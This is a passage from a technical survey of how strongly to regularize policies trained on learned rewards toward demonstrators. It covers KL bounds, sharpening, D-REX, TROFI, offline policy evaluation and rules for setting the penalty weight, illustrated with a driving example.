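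### Rewards without fixed limits

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a version of the bound for rewards with no upper or lower limit. It requires the reward to be *sub-Gaussian* under the reference policy, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with some standard deviation σ. Any policy's gain is then at most σ·√(2·KL). A reward between 0 and 1 has a σ of at most ½, which gives the √(KL/2) bound again.

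For somewhat heavier tails, the limit on improvement has an additional term proportional to the KL divergence. A demonstrator who is usually mediocre but occasionally brilliant therefore leaves more room for improvement than one who is always mediocre.

Mroueh also derives an upper limit on the true gain of a policy trained on a flawed reward. The limit equals the learned gain minus a term that grows with the reward's overestimates. It does not rule out a loss. In the truck example at β = 0.25, the limit is a gain of 1.57, but the policy actually loses 2.31.

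Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate exactly how much learned reward the best KL-penalized policy gains:

learned gain = β · [ KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*) ]

For the optimal policy, log(π\*/π_ref) equals r/β minus a constant. Averaging both sides under π\* and under π_ref, then subtracting, proves the formula. In the truck example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.043 and 0.035, so the gain is 0.078. The sub-Gaussian limit, with σ set to half the range of the rewards, is 0.37.

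They go too far in presenting this as disproof that gains grow with √KL. If the learned reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy gains exactly σ·√(2·KL).

Their experiments show that training can fall well short of the limit. They optimized a 1-billion-parameter model for summarization and a 7-billion-parameter model for safety, using rewards learned from preferences. Best-of-n sampling came close to the highest possible learned reward at every KL divergence, for n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm, stayed substantially below it even after an extensive search over settings. A trained policy can therefore reach its allowed KL divergence through changes that earn little reward. The experiments measured only the learned reward, so they don't show how much true reward either approach gained.

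### Mistakes that scatter and mistakes that agree

One way a policy can outperform its demonstrator is by removing random mistakes. Suppose the policy is trained on a reward inferred from action frequencies, with a KL penalty toward the clone. By the previous section's power formula, this training raises each of the demonstrator's probabilities to a power k greater than 1 and rescales them. This *sharpening* makes the most common action even more common.

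Suppose drivers make the right choice 70% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over three other actions. At k = 2, the policy makes the right choice 94% of the time, and at k = 3 it does so 99% of the time. The effect is larger over a series of decisions. The chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 3% for the drivers to 55% at k = 2 and 92% at k = 3.

Now suppose 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 30% stop. Sharpening reduces the rate of stopping to 16% at k = 2 and 7% at k = 3. In both logs, drivers take one action 70% of the time, and we can't tell from the frequencies whether it is the right one.

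With continuous actions, a policy that outputs the average recorded action removes the scatter in the demonstrations without using a reward. Suppose the loss from merging x km/h too slowly is x², and drivers merge 10 km/h too slowly on average, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. Their average loss is 100 + 25 = 125. A policy that always merges at their average speed has a loss of 100, because it removes the scatter but keeps the error the drivers share.

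Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues tested sharpening on chess in a 2024 paper, *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict moves in human games, using only players rated below a cap. They then sampled moves at a lower temperature τ, with each move's probability raised to the power 1/τ. Models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 played at a rating of about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model with a cap of 1,500 did not clearly exceed it, which the researchers attribute to less diverse data.

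The chess result is good evidence that a copy of many flawed players can beat all of them. The copy works like a majority vote, in which one player's blunder is outvoted by the better moves that most others would make. But the chess models had no learned reward and no closeness constraint. A designer who infers a reward should compare the trained policy with a sharpened clone. If the two perform equally well, the reward has probably added nothing beyond the effect of sharpening.

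Averaging several learned rewards has the same limitation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if n independent reward models are each correct on average, the result of training on their mean approaches that of training on the correct reward, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. But ten rewards inferred from the same timid drivers would all favor timidity, and so would their average.

### Joining the good parts of different drives

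A policy can also improve by combining different demonstrators' strengths. Suppose driver A merges promptly but takes the exit late, and driver B merges hesitantly but exits smoothly. Each maneuver done well earns 0.5, so every recorded drive earns 0.5. A policy that merges like A and exits like B earns 1, even though no recorded drive does both.

Whether the closeness constraint allows this combination depends partly on what the clone can observe. If the state at the exit doesn't reveal how the car merged, a clone performs each of the two good maneuvers half the time, and the combined policy has an episode KL of 2·log 2, or about 1.39, from the clone. If the clone can see the whole drive so far, it can learn that prompt mergers always exit late, and the combined policy's divergence from it is then infinite. Ranking or reweighting whole recorded drives can't produce the combination.

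The designer also needs a reward that identifies the better half of each drive. With the true reward, value-based training can find that half, since the value of merging promptly includes the value of a smooth exit later. A reward inferred from how often drivers chose each maneuver does not help, because they chose each one equally often.

With a third driver and a third maneuver, sharpening would be enough if each driver did a different maneuver badly, because two of the three would do each maneuver well. But if only one driver in twenty has each skill, sharpening removes all the skills. To improve on such data, the designer has to add information that the action frequencies don't contain.

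### Rankings made by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, get this information from a simple assumption: a cloned policy performs worse as more of its actions become random. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing its action with a random one with probability ε. Use several values of ε between 0 and 1.
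3. Fit a reward network that gives a higher total to the runs with less noise.
4. Train a new policy to maximize that reward.

Rankings contain information that demonstrations lack. If a demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, the log doesn't show which of the other two is harmless and which is disastrous, but a ranking of all three does. Brown and colleagues calculate that about seven random comparisons are enough to eliminate 99% of the wrong rewards. This assumes that each comparison rules out half of those remaining, which comparisons between noise levels may not do.

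They also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The trained policy beats the demonstrator if

demonstrator's shortfall > feature gap + 2·(largest reward error)/(1 − γ)

The shortfall is the difference in true return between the best possible policy and the demonstrator. The feature gap is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the trained policy and the best possible one.

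The condition is demanding because the reward error has to be small in every state. If γ = 0.99, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the error is at most 0.01 in every state, the last term is 2, and returns can range from 0 to 100. In the truck example, the learned reward is wrong by 5 on the shoulder, which makes the last term 1,000, even though no policy in that example could fall short by more than 300.

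A closeness constraint also makes the condition harder to meet. Keeping the policy near a flawed demonstrator tends to keep it away from the best policy, which enlarges the feature gap. If the policy copies the demonstrator exactly, the condition can never hold.

Brown and colleagues used partly trained agents as demonstrators, with one recording for each simulated robot and ten for each Atari game. The table shows true returns. The adversarial method comes from Ho and Ermon.

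| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | Adversarial imitation | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| Half-Cheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 62 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −3 | −10 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 365 | 1,123 |

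D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. Part of the success may come from selection, since Brown and colleagues trained three policies for each task and reported the one with the highest true return. The Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Hopper, the adversarial method, which uses no ranking, did better than D-REX. On every game except Pong, though, D-REX also beat an agent rewarded only for staying alive.

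PPO trained these policies online, with no penalty for departing from the demonstrations. On Half-Cheetah, the policy scored five times as high as the demonstration, and a strong constraint might well have prevented that improvement. D-REX also has to run the noisy clone, so a designer with only a fixed log would have to run it in a learned model of the environment.

Ranking runs by how little noise was added to them doesn't correct habits the demonstrators share. Suppose drivers at a stop sign roll through 70% of the time, stop fully 20% of the time and wait too long 10% of the time. If they chose among these three actions at random, they would stop fully 33% of the time. Runs with less noise would contain fewer full stops, so a reward fitted to the ranking could penalize stopping. The ranking might still be right overall, because random driving causes crashes, but it would be wrong about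 this habit.

### Ranked recordings and offline training

TROFI, Sestini and colleagues' method, uses the same kind of reward network but trains a constrained policy offline, so it is the closest of these methods to the setting where designers have only a log. Designers still need the rankings, however.

The TROFI scores reported earlier used the best amount of ranking data for each dataset. When the same fraction was ranked in every dataset, the total score over the twelve locomotion datasets was 960 with all recordings ranked, 987 with half, 971 with a tenth and 963 with a twentieth. The true reward gave 992. A twentieth of the Hopper data was ten recordings, which a person could plausibly rank, though with more mistakes than in the experiments, which ranked recordings by true return.

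It is harder to judge whether TROFI beat its demonstrators by much. On mediocre data, it scored 80 for Hopper and 77 for Walker2d, while cloning scored 30 and 11. But those clones were weak. Li, Misra and colleagues' clones scored 53 and 68 on the corresponding datasets, and measured against them, TROFI's gains would shrink to 27 and 9 points. On expert data for Half-Cheetah, TROFI scored 96 and cloning scored 105. In a 3D city game, TROFI scored 34.5 and cloning 33.8, while training with the true reward scored 34.4 and training with a constant reward scored 33.1, so the learned reward hardly mattered.

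On mediocre Half-Cheetah data, the policy trained with the learned reward even scored higher than the one trained with the true reward, 55 to 48. Sestini and colleagues found that value estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with actual discounted rewards when using the learned reward, compared with 0.14 when using the true one. Performance with the true reward improved when they linearly transformed it to resemble the learned one. This suggests that some of the advantage came from the reward's scale or zero point, which can affect TD3+BC, rather than from better information about the task.

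### Limits on how bad each demonstrator is

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead have the designer declare a number ε for each demonstrator, the most that the demonstrator's return could fall short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

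In the example of drivers A and B, each mistake lowers the driver's reward by 0.5, so the designer can declare ε = 0.5 for both. This rules out a reward under which A does both maneuvers well, because B would then fall short by 1, more than ε allows. Two possibilities remain. Either each driver's good maneuver is the one described, or each driver's apparent mistake is the right choice and the other maneuver is the mistake.

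To choose among the remaining rewards, the method compares the demonstrators with a policy known to be worse and picks the reward that separates them most. Comparing the two drivers with a learner who merges hesitantly and exits late is enough to determine the choice. A random policy can't be used for this comparison because it chooses each maneuver half the time, as the two drivers do on average.

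Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first applies if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behavior. The second doesn't need a nearly optimal demonstrator, but it requires that under every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator would be further from optimal than its declared limit allows. Both guarantees assume that the limits are correct. If a limit is too low, the method can exclude the true reward, and if it is too high, the method excludes very little. They suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown.

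The main test used a 20 × 20 grid with twenty shortcut portals. In one version, each demonstrator knew a single portal and ignored the rest. The test measured how far the ideal policy, which uses every portal correctly, fell short of the best return under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy inference, it barely moved, from 0.564 to 0.550, probably because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal, so a reward fitted to the combined data favors walking past it.

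In a second version, the demonstrators steadily improved, and the last one knew every portal. The shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

This is promising evidence that a reward can combine skills that no single demonstrator has. However, the shortfall would also be zero under a constant reward, because every policy would then be optimal. The comparison with a worse policy makes such a reward less likely, but the experiment didn't include training policies on the learned rewards to check.

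A constraint could also stop a policy from acting on what the reward has captured. If all 20 demonstrators reach a portal equally often and only one uses it, a policy cloned from them uses it 5% of the time. Under a KL penalty with weight β, using the portal needs an advantage of about 5.1β for the policy to do so 90% of the time. A support constraint would let the policy use the portal freely, but it would also allow any equally rare mistake.

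### Language models that learn a reward from demonstrations

Developers usually start training a chatbot by teaching it to imitate answers that people wrote, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Several groups have tried inferring a reward from those answers instead. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), Jiaxiang Li and colleagues look for a reward whose best KL-penalized policy makes the written answers as likely as possible, so the KL penalty is part of the inference. They report better results than SFT for models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

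This method would reproduce the distribution of human answers if the reward were fully flexible and training were perfect, because it uses the same penalty to infer the reward and to train the policy. Its improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which clones the human answers, could come entirely from imitating them more closely, so the comparison doesn't show that the policy does better than the people who wrote them.

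Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues reached a similar result in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They showed that one form of inverse reinforcement learning amounts to ordinary cloning plus a term that makes the values of successive words consistent, and that this version can train on a fixed dataset without generating new text. Its main advantage was that answers stayed more varied while task performance held up or improved. These gains are useful, but they are different from correcting the demonstrators' mistakes.

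In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), Bo Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward but does nothing to keep the model near its starting point. Lowering the learning rate, which makes the model move less, raised win rates by up to 6 percentage points. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Locke Cai and Ivan Provilkov train a critic to tell a model's answers from an expert's, and train the model to write answers that the critic classifies as the expert's. On number puzzles, mathematics and poetry, this beat other methods that don't check answers automatically. The model generated new answers throughout training, so the result doesn't come from a fixed log alone.

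Kim and colleagues come closest to asking whether a language model's reward can go beyond its demonstrators. They used arithmetic problems that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as addition and multiplication. Each of five artificial demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote dummy calls for the rest. The researchers measured how often the learned reward scored a perfect answer above one with at most one error. The rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. Maximum-entropy inference averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

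They did not train a policy to produce the answers, and a KL penalty could make that difficult. In any chain that needs two different tools, every demonstrated answer contains a dummy call. A language model conditions on everything written so far, so a clone could learn that a correct addition comes before a dummy multiplication. A correct chain would then be very unlikely under the clone, and a policy that wrote one would receive a large penalty even if the learned reward were right.

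## Can the best strength be picked by comparing trained policies offline?

Suppose a designer has inferred a reward from a driving log, trained five policies on that reward, each with a different regularization strength β, and must choose one to drive real cars. If the designer could run each policy and observe its true reward, the choice would be easy. With only the log, the designer has to predict how each policy would perform from recordings of other people's driving. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*.

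### Estimating a return from the log

*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded actions. For a single decision, the estimate of a policy's average reward is

average over the recorded actions of [ π(a)/π_ref(a) ] · r(a)

An action that the policy takes twice as often as the demonstrator counts double in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased if π_ref matches the demonstrator and the demonstrator has some chance of taking any action the policy might take.

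An estimate from a single log can still be badly wrong. In the truck example, the policy trained at β = 0.25 uses the hard shoulder 883 times as often as the drivers. Suppose the log contains 1,000 decisions and the designer has the correct reward of −2 for the shoulder. If the log includes one use of the shoulder, the estimate is about −1.66, which is right. With two uses, it is about −3.43. With none, which happens 37% of the time, it is about 0.10.

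*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) mentions two standard ways to reduce this variance, normalizing the weights and capping them. Both can hide the danger here. In a log with no use of the shoulder, normalizing the weights by their sum raises the estimate for the β = 0.25 policy to 0.88, above the 0.71 for the β = 1 policy, so the worst policy looks better. In a log with one use, capping the weights at 10 raises the estimate from −1.66 to 0.08.

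Each recording's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. The steering bias from an earlier section changes each action only slightly, but over the 90 steps of a nine-second scene, 1 + χ² grows to about 37. By the rule of thumb n/(1 + χ²), 1,000 recorded scenes have an effective sample size of about 27.

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) avoids these ratios. It holds the policy fixed and trains a new Q-function for it with the usual target. The estimated return is the average of Q over the starting states, with actions chosen by the policy. Because the policy is fixed, it can't move toward actions that Q overestimates, but Q is still a guess wherever the policy chooses actions that the log doesn't contain.

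As an example, take the driver who first chooses between an exit with a reward of 2 and following the truck, which leads to the three-action decision. FQE first learns the average reward of the policy's choices behind the truck, then uses it as the value of following the truck. With enough data and no discounting, it gives these estimates for policies trained with policy regularization:

| Policy | FQE with the correct reward | FQE with the learned reward |
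|---|---|---|
| reference | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| β = 1 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| β = 0.25 | −1.49 | 2.72 |

FQE ranks the best of the three policies first when it uses the correct reward, but with the learned reward it ranks the policy that usually drives on the shoulder first. Its estimates are accurate in both columns, but those in the second column measure return under the learned reward rather than the correct one.

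### The learned return picks the weakest penalty

The same thing happens for any learned reward, if each policy exactly maximizes its penalized objective. Let π₁ be the policy trained at a weak penalty β₁ and π₂ the policy trained at a stronger penalty β₂. Write J for the learned return and D for the distance from the reference. Each policy is the best one at its own strength, so

J(π₁) − β₁·D(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) − β₁·D(π₂)

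J(π₂) − β₂·D(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) − β₂·D(π₁)

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)·(D(π₁) − D(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₁ is at least as far from the reference as π₂. The first inequality then implies that J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂). A designer who ranks the policies by learned return will therefore choose the smallest β on the list, unless there is a tie. This holds for any distance measure and any task length.

Subtracting β₀ times each policy's distance from the demonstrations from its learned return doesn't solve the problem, because the policy trained at β₀ has the highest penalized score by definition. The designer would already have to know the right strength to choose β₀.

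The learned return is still useful for finding failed training runs. If a policy trained with a weak penalty has a lower learned return than one trained with a strong penalty, something went wrong in training or in the evaluation. This comparison can reveal errors in Q but not in the reward.

Two studies of imitation with online training tried selecting policies by learned return. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) found that this performed poorly, usually worse than choosing the policy whose actions best matched the demonstrations. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the learned return rose and then fell during training on three simulated robots, while the true return did not follow the same pattern. Both studies attribute at least part of the problem to rewards that changed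 during training, which makes scores from different runs or times hard to compare. Inferring one reward and keeping it fixed avoids that problem, but selecting by learned return still favors the weakest penalty.

### Offline selection with the correct reward

Paine and colleagues studied how well offline selection works when the log contains the true reward. For each simulated task, they trained 256 policies with three algorithms that update Q in the same way but differ in how closely the policy follows the data. The algorithms were behavior cloning; critic regularized regression (CRR), which clones the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated value; and D4PG, which only maximizes Q. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual return.

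The Q-functions from training overestimated returns on every task, most for D4PG and least for cloning. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, these estimates ranked D4PG's policies best, though they performed worst. So even with the correct reward, errors in the value estimates can favor the policy with the weakest constraint.

Retraining Q with FQE reduced the overestimation considerably. For cloned and CRR policies, the rank correlation between estimated and actual returns (1 means identical order) was above 0.9 on most tasks. Running only the five policies with the highest estimates and keeping the best would often have done almost as well as running them all. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained low.

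This is good evidence that offline selection can work among policies that stay near the data, if the reward is right. But FQE has its own settings, and Paine and colleagues say that how to choose them is an open problem, although they found that the results didn't depend much on how long FQE trained.

A designer may also be able to afford a few real trials. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, asked how an algorithm's performance depends on the number of trained policies that someone can run before choosing one. They calculated the expected true return of the best policy among those tried, when the designer picks which ones to try at random. For a simulated hopping robot, the results were:

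| Algorithm | One policy tried | Two tried | Three tried | All tried | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,507 | 15 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 2,062 | 12 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,668 | 12 |

CQL has the best final score, but a designer who could try only one CQL policy would get 63% of that score on average, slightly less than with cloning. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave each algorithm the same number of settings in energy management, stock trading and industrial control, and found that cloning was also competitive there on small budgets. Published scores usually correspond to the "all tried" column, so they are of little use for predicting how well a policy chosen offline will perform.

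Their calculation also applies to choosing β. With N policies sorted from worst to best, and B random picks that may repeat, the expected best is

Σᵢ vᵢ · [ (i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B ]

where vᵢ is the true return of the policy in position i. For the clone and the four trained policies in the truck example, this is 0.17 with one pick, 0.56 with two and 0.64 with three. Even three trials leave the designer slightly worse off on average than just using the clone, which earns 0.647. There is also a 49% chance that one of the three trials puts the shoulder policy on a real road. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure suits such risky settings poorly, because it counts only the best policy.

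Trials don't validate the learned reward either, because a policy may do well for reasons unrelated to its reward. Li, Misra and colleagues found this when they trained policies on meaningless rewards.

### Tuning on the true reward

Many published results depend on choices that a designer without the true reward couldn't make. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the weight on the cloning term as ranging from 0.0005 to 1.0 for ReBRAC, the method from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and as fixed at 1.0 for TD3+BC. If the rest of the objective stayed the same, a given slope of Q could move the policy 2,000 times as far at ReBRAC's lowest weight as at its highest. Choosing a weight from that range is much harder for a designer who can't test the candidates against the true reward.

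Even a default setting can depend on the true reward. Sestini and colleagues used TD3+BC's default weight to train on learned rewards. Fujimoto and Gu had already tested that weight on the same simulated robots with the true rewards.

Research on imitation often does the same. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each setting ten times during training and kept the one with the highest average reward over ten trials. Hussenot and colleagues point out that a designer who had such a reward in practice could train on it directly and wouldn't need imitation.

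They also found that when they chose settings by true return, some imitation policies clearly outperformed the demonstrator, although every algorithm in the study only tries to match it. They attribute this to the selection. If a policy beats its demonstrator after such tuning, that is therefore weak evidence that its reward or its constraint is responsible.

### Testing on held-out demonstrations

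The easiest substitute for the true reward is how well each policy predicts held-out demonstrations, measured by average log loss per decision. A policy that copies the demonstrator exactly has the lowest loss.

If the drivers behave like the reference policy in the truck example, the loss is 0.618 for the clone, 0.652 at β = 1, 0.821 at β = 0.5 and 3.226 at β = 0.25. This test identifies the dangerous policy, but it also ranks the clone above the policy at β = 1, even though that policy earns more true reward. When the reference is a good clone, the loss is always lowest at the strongest penalty. With a uniform reference policy and a reward inferred by maximum entropy, the loss is instead lowest at the β that reproduces the demonstrator.

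Hussenot and colleagues saw this preference in practice. When they used action error to choose both the algorithm and its settings, the results were similar to those of cloning, even where another algorithm was better. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that choosing the policy with the smallest action error often worked reasonably well, and suggested that this choice may act as another form of regularization, applied after training. Random selection was sometimes just as good, especially when only a few trials were possible.

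Held-out prediction is also unreliable for ranking the cloned policies themselves. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) tested this on eight simulated robot tasks with two arms or hands. They saved each cloned policy at 12 points in training, measured each version's success rate over 200 trials, and checked how well several offline tests ranked the versions. The table shows averages over ten training runs per task, using ten held-out demonstrations. The last column is the success rate lost by choosing offline, as a share of the gap between the best and worst versions.

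| Test | Rank correlation | Chose the best version | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss on held-out data | 0.52 | 31% | 24% |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 0% | 50% |
| Distance from nearby expert actions | 0.60 | 25% | 15% |
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 8% |

These averages are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.93. On a real robot arm, squared action error and held-out loss ranked versions of one type of policy in roughly the reverse order of their success. For a larger pretrained policy, both measures had a moderate positive correlation with success.

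Action error fails because it treats all mistakes alike. Kim, Nah and Lee added small errors throughout one policy's actions in one test, and larger errors only at the delicate moments when the robot aligned the lid of a box in another. The average action error was almost the same in both tests, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second.

RACE, their own method, uses the demonstrators' variation to decide which differences matter:

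1. For each recorded state, find similar states in the held-out recordings and measure how much the actions there differ. A chosen percentile of these differences becomes the tolerance.
2. Give the policy's action a score of 1 if it is within the tolerance, and a lower score if it is not. An error of twice the tolerance scores e⁻¹, or 0.37, when only one kind of movement is involved.
3. Multiply the scores along the recording, so that a large error also reduces the credit for everything after it. Then average the running products.

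If the only large error scores 0.37, the whole recording scores about 0.43 when the error comes a tenth of the way through and about 0.94 when it comes nine tenths of the way through.

This scoring has an advantage over log loss for choosing β because policies within the tolerance all score 1, so it can reject a large departure without requiring the closest copy. But if all the drivers merge at nearly the same wrong speed, the tolerance is narrow and a policy that merges correctly scores badly. Kim, Nah and Lee compared cloned policies at different stages of training, not policies trained at different β, so their results don't show how well RACE would choose a strength. Using the same settings for every task lowered RACE's rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.69, and tuning them for each task would presumably require some known success rates.

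### Comparing the states that policies visit

Prediction tests use only recorded states, so they can miss a policy that slowly drifts away from the demonstrations. The steering bias from earlier moves the car 20 cm off its usual line, but for a policy that predicts the average shift, it raises the squared action error by only 4%.

Hussenot and colleagues measured this kind of drift with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. They used cloning and two online imitation methods to train more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated tasks, including walking robots and a robot hand. They then simulated designers who each tried 25 random settings and had to choose one without seeing the true reward.

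Choosing the policy whose visited states were closest to the demonstrator's worked best for all three algorithms. On average, the chosen policies performed about as well as the demonstrator on both groups of tasks. Choosing by action error worked less well, though in some cases the chosen policies reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score. On the robot-hand tasks, policies chosen by any of these substitutes fell well short of the best true scores for all three algorithms.

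This is the strongest result for choosing the strength without the true reward, but it comes from nearly ideal conditions. The demonstrators were skilled, so copying them was the right goal, and the researchers ran every policy for ten episodes to see which states it visited. A designer with only a log would have to rely on a learned model of the environment, which could fail to show that a policy had drifted from the demonstrations.

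State distance can detect compounding errors and reward exploitation that leads to unfamiliar states, but not a fault that the demonstrators share. Selecting by it means picking the β that best reproduces the demonstrators' states. That β may be smaller than the largest on the list if the clone drifts and the learned reward helps bring the car back. If the demonstrator is flawed, the selected penalty will still be too strong. Hussenot and colleagues leave flawed demonstrators to future work.

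They also tested a looser measure, which checks only whether the visited states resemble any demonstrated ones. A network learns to predict the output of a second, random network on the demonstrated states, and a large prediction error on another state indicates that it is unfamiliar. Choosing the penalty strength by this measure worked well for the walking robots but less well for the robot hand. Because the measure ignores how often a policy visits each state, it allows weaker penalties than the Wasserstein distance does, and it could accept a policy that spends all its time repeating one recorded mistake.

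Another option is to find the best setting on a similar task with a known reward and reuse it. Hussenot and colleagues found this less reliable than comparing states, even when they averaged over all the other tasks in the same group. With adversarial imitation, settings chosen for a hopping robot scored 0.08 at opening a door, compared with 1.04 for settings chosen on the door task, on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1. Settings for cloning transferred better. The best strength for one task may also depend on how wrong the learned reward was there, which can differ in the next task.

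### Asking several rewards, or several people

A designer can also train several reward networks on different parts of the log and check whether they agree about a policy. Suppose three networks all give the correct rewards for staying in the lane and overtaking, but score the shoulder at 3, 0 and −2, and the policies were trained on the first network. The policy at β = 0.5 has the highest average score across the three networks, 0.730, but its true reward is below the clone's. If the designer instead compares the policies by the lowest score each gets from any network, the policy at β = 1 comes first, and it is the best of the policies.

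The lowest score works here because one network happens to score the shoulder correctly. If the three scores were 3, 2 and 1, even the lowest would favor β = 0.25. Disagreement can reveal errors that vary between networks, such as guesses about rarely recorded actions, but not a bias toward timid driving that they all learned from the same drivers. Using the average or lowest score tends to favor a stronger penalty than the reward used in training would, but it may still select the weakest penalty if the networks share an error.

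Held-out rankings add new information. People can rank some recordings, and the designer can check how often the learned reward puts them in the same order. If the reward favors timid driving and the people don't, this test can expose the error. The result is the same for every strength β, because all the policies were trained on the same reward. The test can therefore help a designer choose between rewards or decide not to trust one, but it can't determine which strength to use.

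Paine and colleagues tested a way to use such judgments to score individual policies. Each policy's score was the average Q-value over actions in successful recordings minus the average over all recorded actions. A designer could calculate this score if people labeled each recording a success or a failure, but training Q would still require a reward. In the experiments, success meant a true return above a threshold, and the researchers reported results for the best of several thresholds. Even so, the score ranked policies less accurately than FQE's estimated return on nearly every task. The score also grows with the scale of Q, so it could rank weakly constrained policies too high if their values are inflated.

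To choose β using rankings, people would have to judge the trained policies' behavior as well as the demonstrators'. Without trial runs, they could watch the policies drive in a learned model of the environment. This could reveal a car using the hard shoulder even if the learned reward for doing so is high, and it wouldn't automatically favor a strong or a weak penalty. But people can judge only the simulated driving, and the model may be wrong about the shoulder too.

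## Can the strength be set by rule or made to matter less?

If a designer can't find the right regularization strength by comparing trained policies offline, they could calculate it from a formula or use a method whose results depend less on it. Both approaches still require a judgment about how wrong the learned reward is, and differ mainly in where that judgment comes from.

### A formula based on correlation

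The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues on correlated rewards implies a specific objective:

maximize over π:  J_learned(π) − λ·√χ²,  with λ = σ_learned · √(1 − r²)

Here J_learned is the average learned reward, χ² compares occupancy measures, and r is the correlation between the learned and true rewards on reference behavior. The designer can estimate σ_learned, the standard deviation of the learned reward, from the log. The coefficient λ is 0.87·σ_learned if r is 0.5, and 0.44·σ_learned if r is 0.9.

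In the truck example, the correct r is 0.79. The table shows what happens if the designer assumes other values:

| Assumed r | λ / σ_learned | Shoulder | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.9% | 0.944 |
| 0.79 | 0.62 | 2.6% | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 4.0% | 0.881 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 7.8% | 0.766 |
| 0.97 | 0.24 | 100% | −2 |

The formula works well here over a wide range of assumed correlations. Even with a poor guess of 0.5, the policy earns far more than the 0.679 of the best KL-penalized policy in the earlier table. But if the designer assumes a correlation above about 0.965, the policy always uses the shoulder.

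Estimating r requires some true scores. Laidlaw and colleagues' result on squared error implies that, to be sure r is at least 0.9, a designer would have to show that the learned reward's mean squared error on reference behavior is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance.

Suppose people score 200 randomly chosen decisions from the log. There is an 82% chance that none of them involves the shoulder. If none does, the learned and true rewards agree on the whole sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. A sample of this size can therefore lead to the worst policy in the table. The formula also depends only on r², so it gives the same coefficient for the timid drivers' reward, whose correlation is −0.68, as for a useful reward with a correlation of 0.68.

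Laidlaw and colleagues tried coefficients between 0.01 and 1 times σ_learned on their four longer tasks, so their results show how a fixed rule would have performed. The table gives median true rewards, with those for traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Task | Reference | λ = σ | λ = σ/2 | Best λ tried | Result at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.85 | −1.38 | σ/5 | −1.15 |
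| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.34 | σ/50 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −113.3 | −50.9 | σ/5 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 7.99 | 8.61 | σ/5 | 9.17 |

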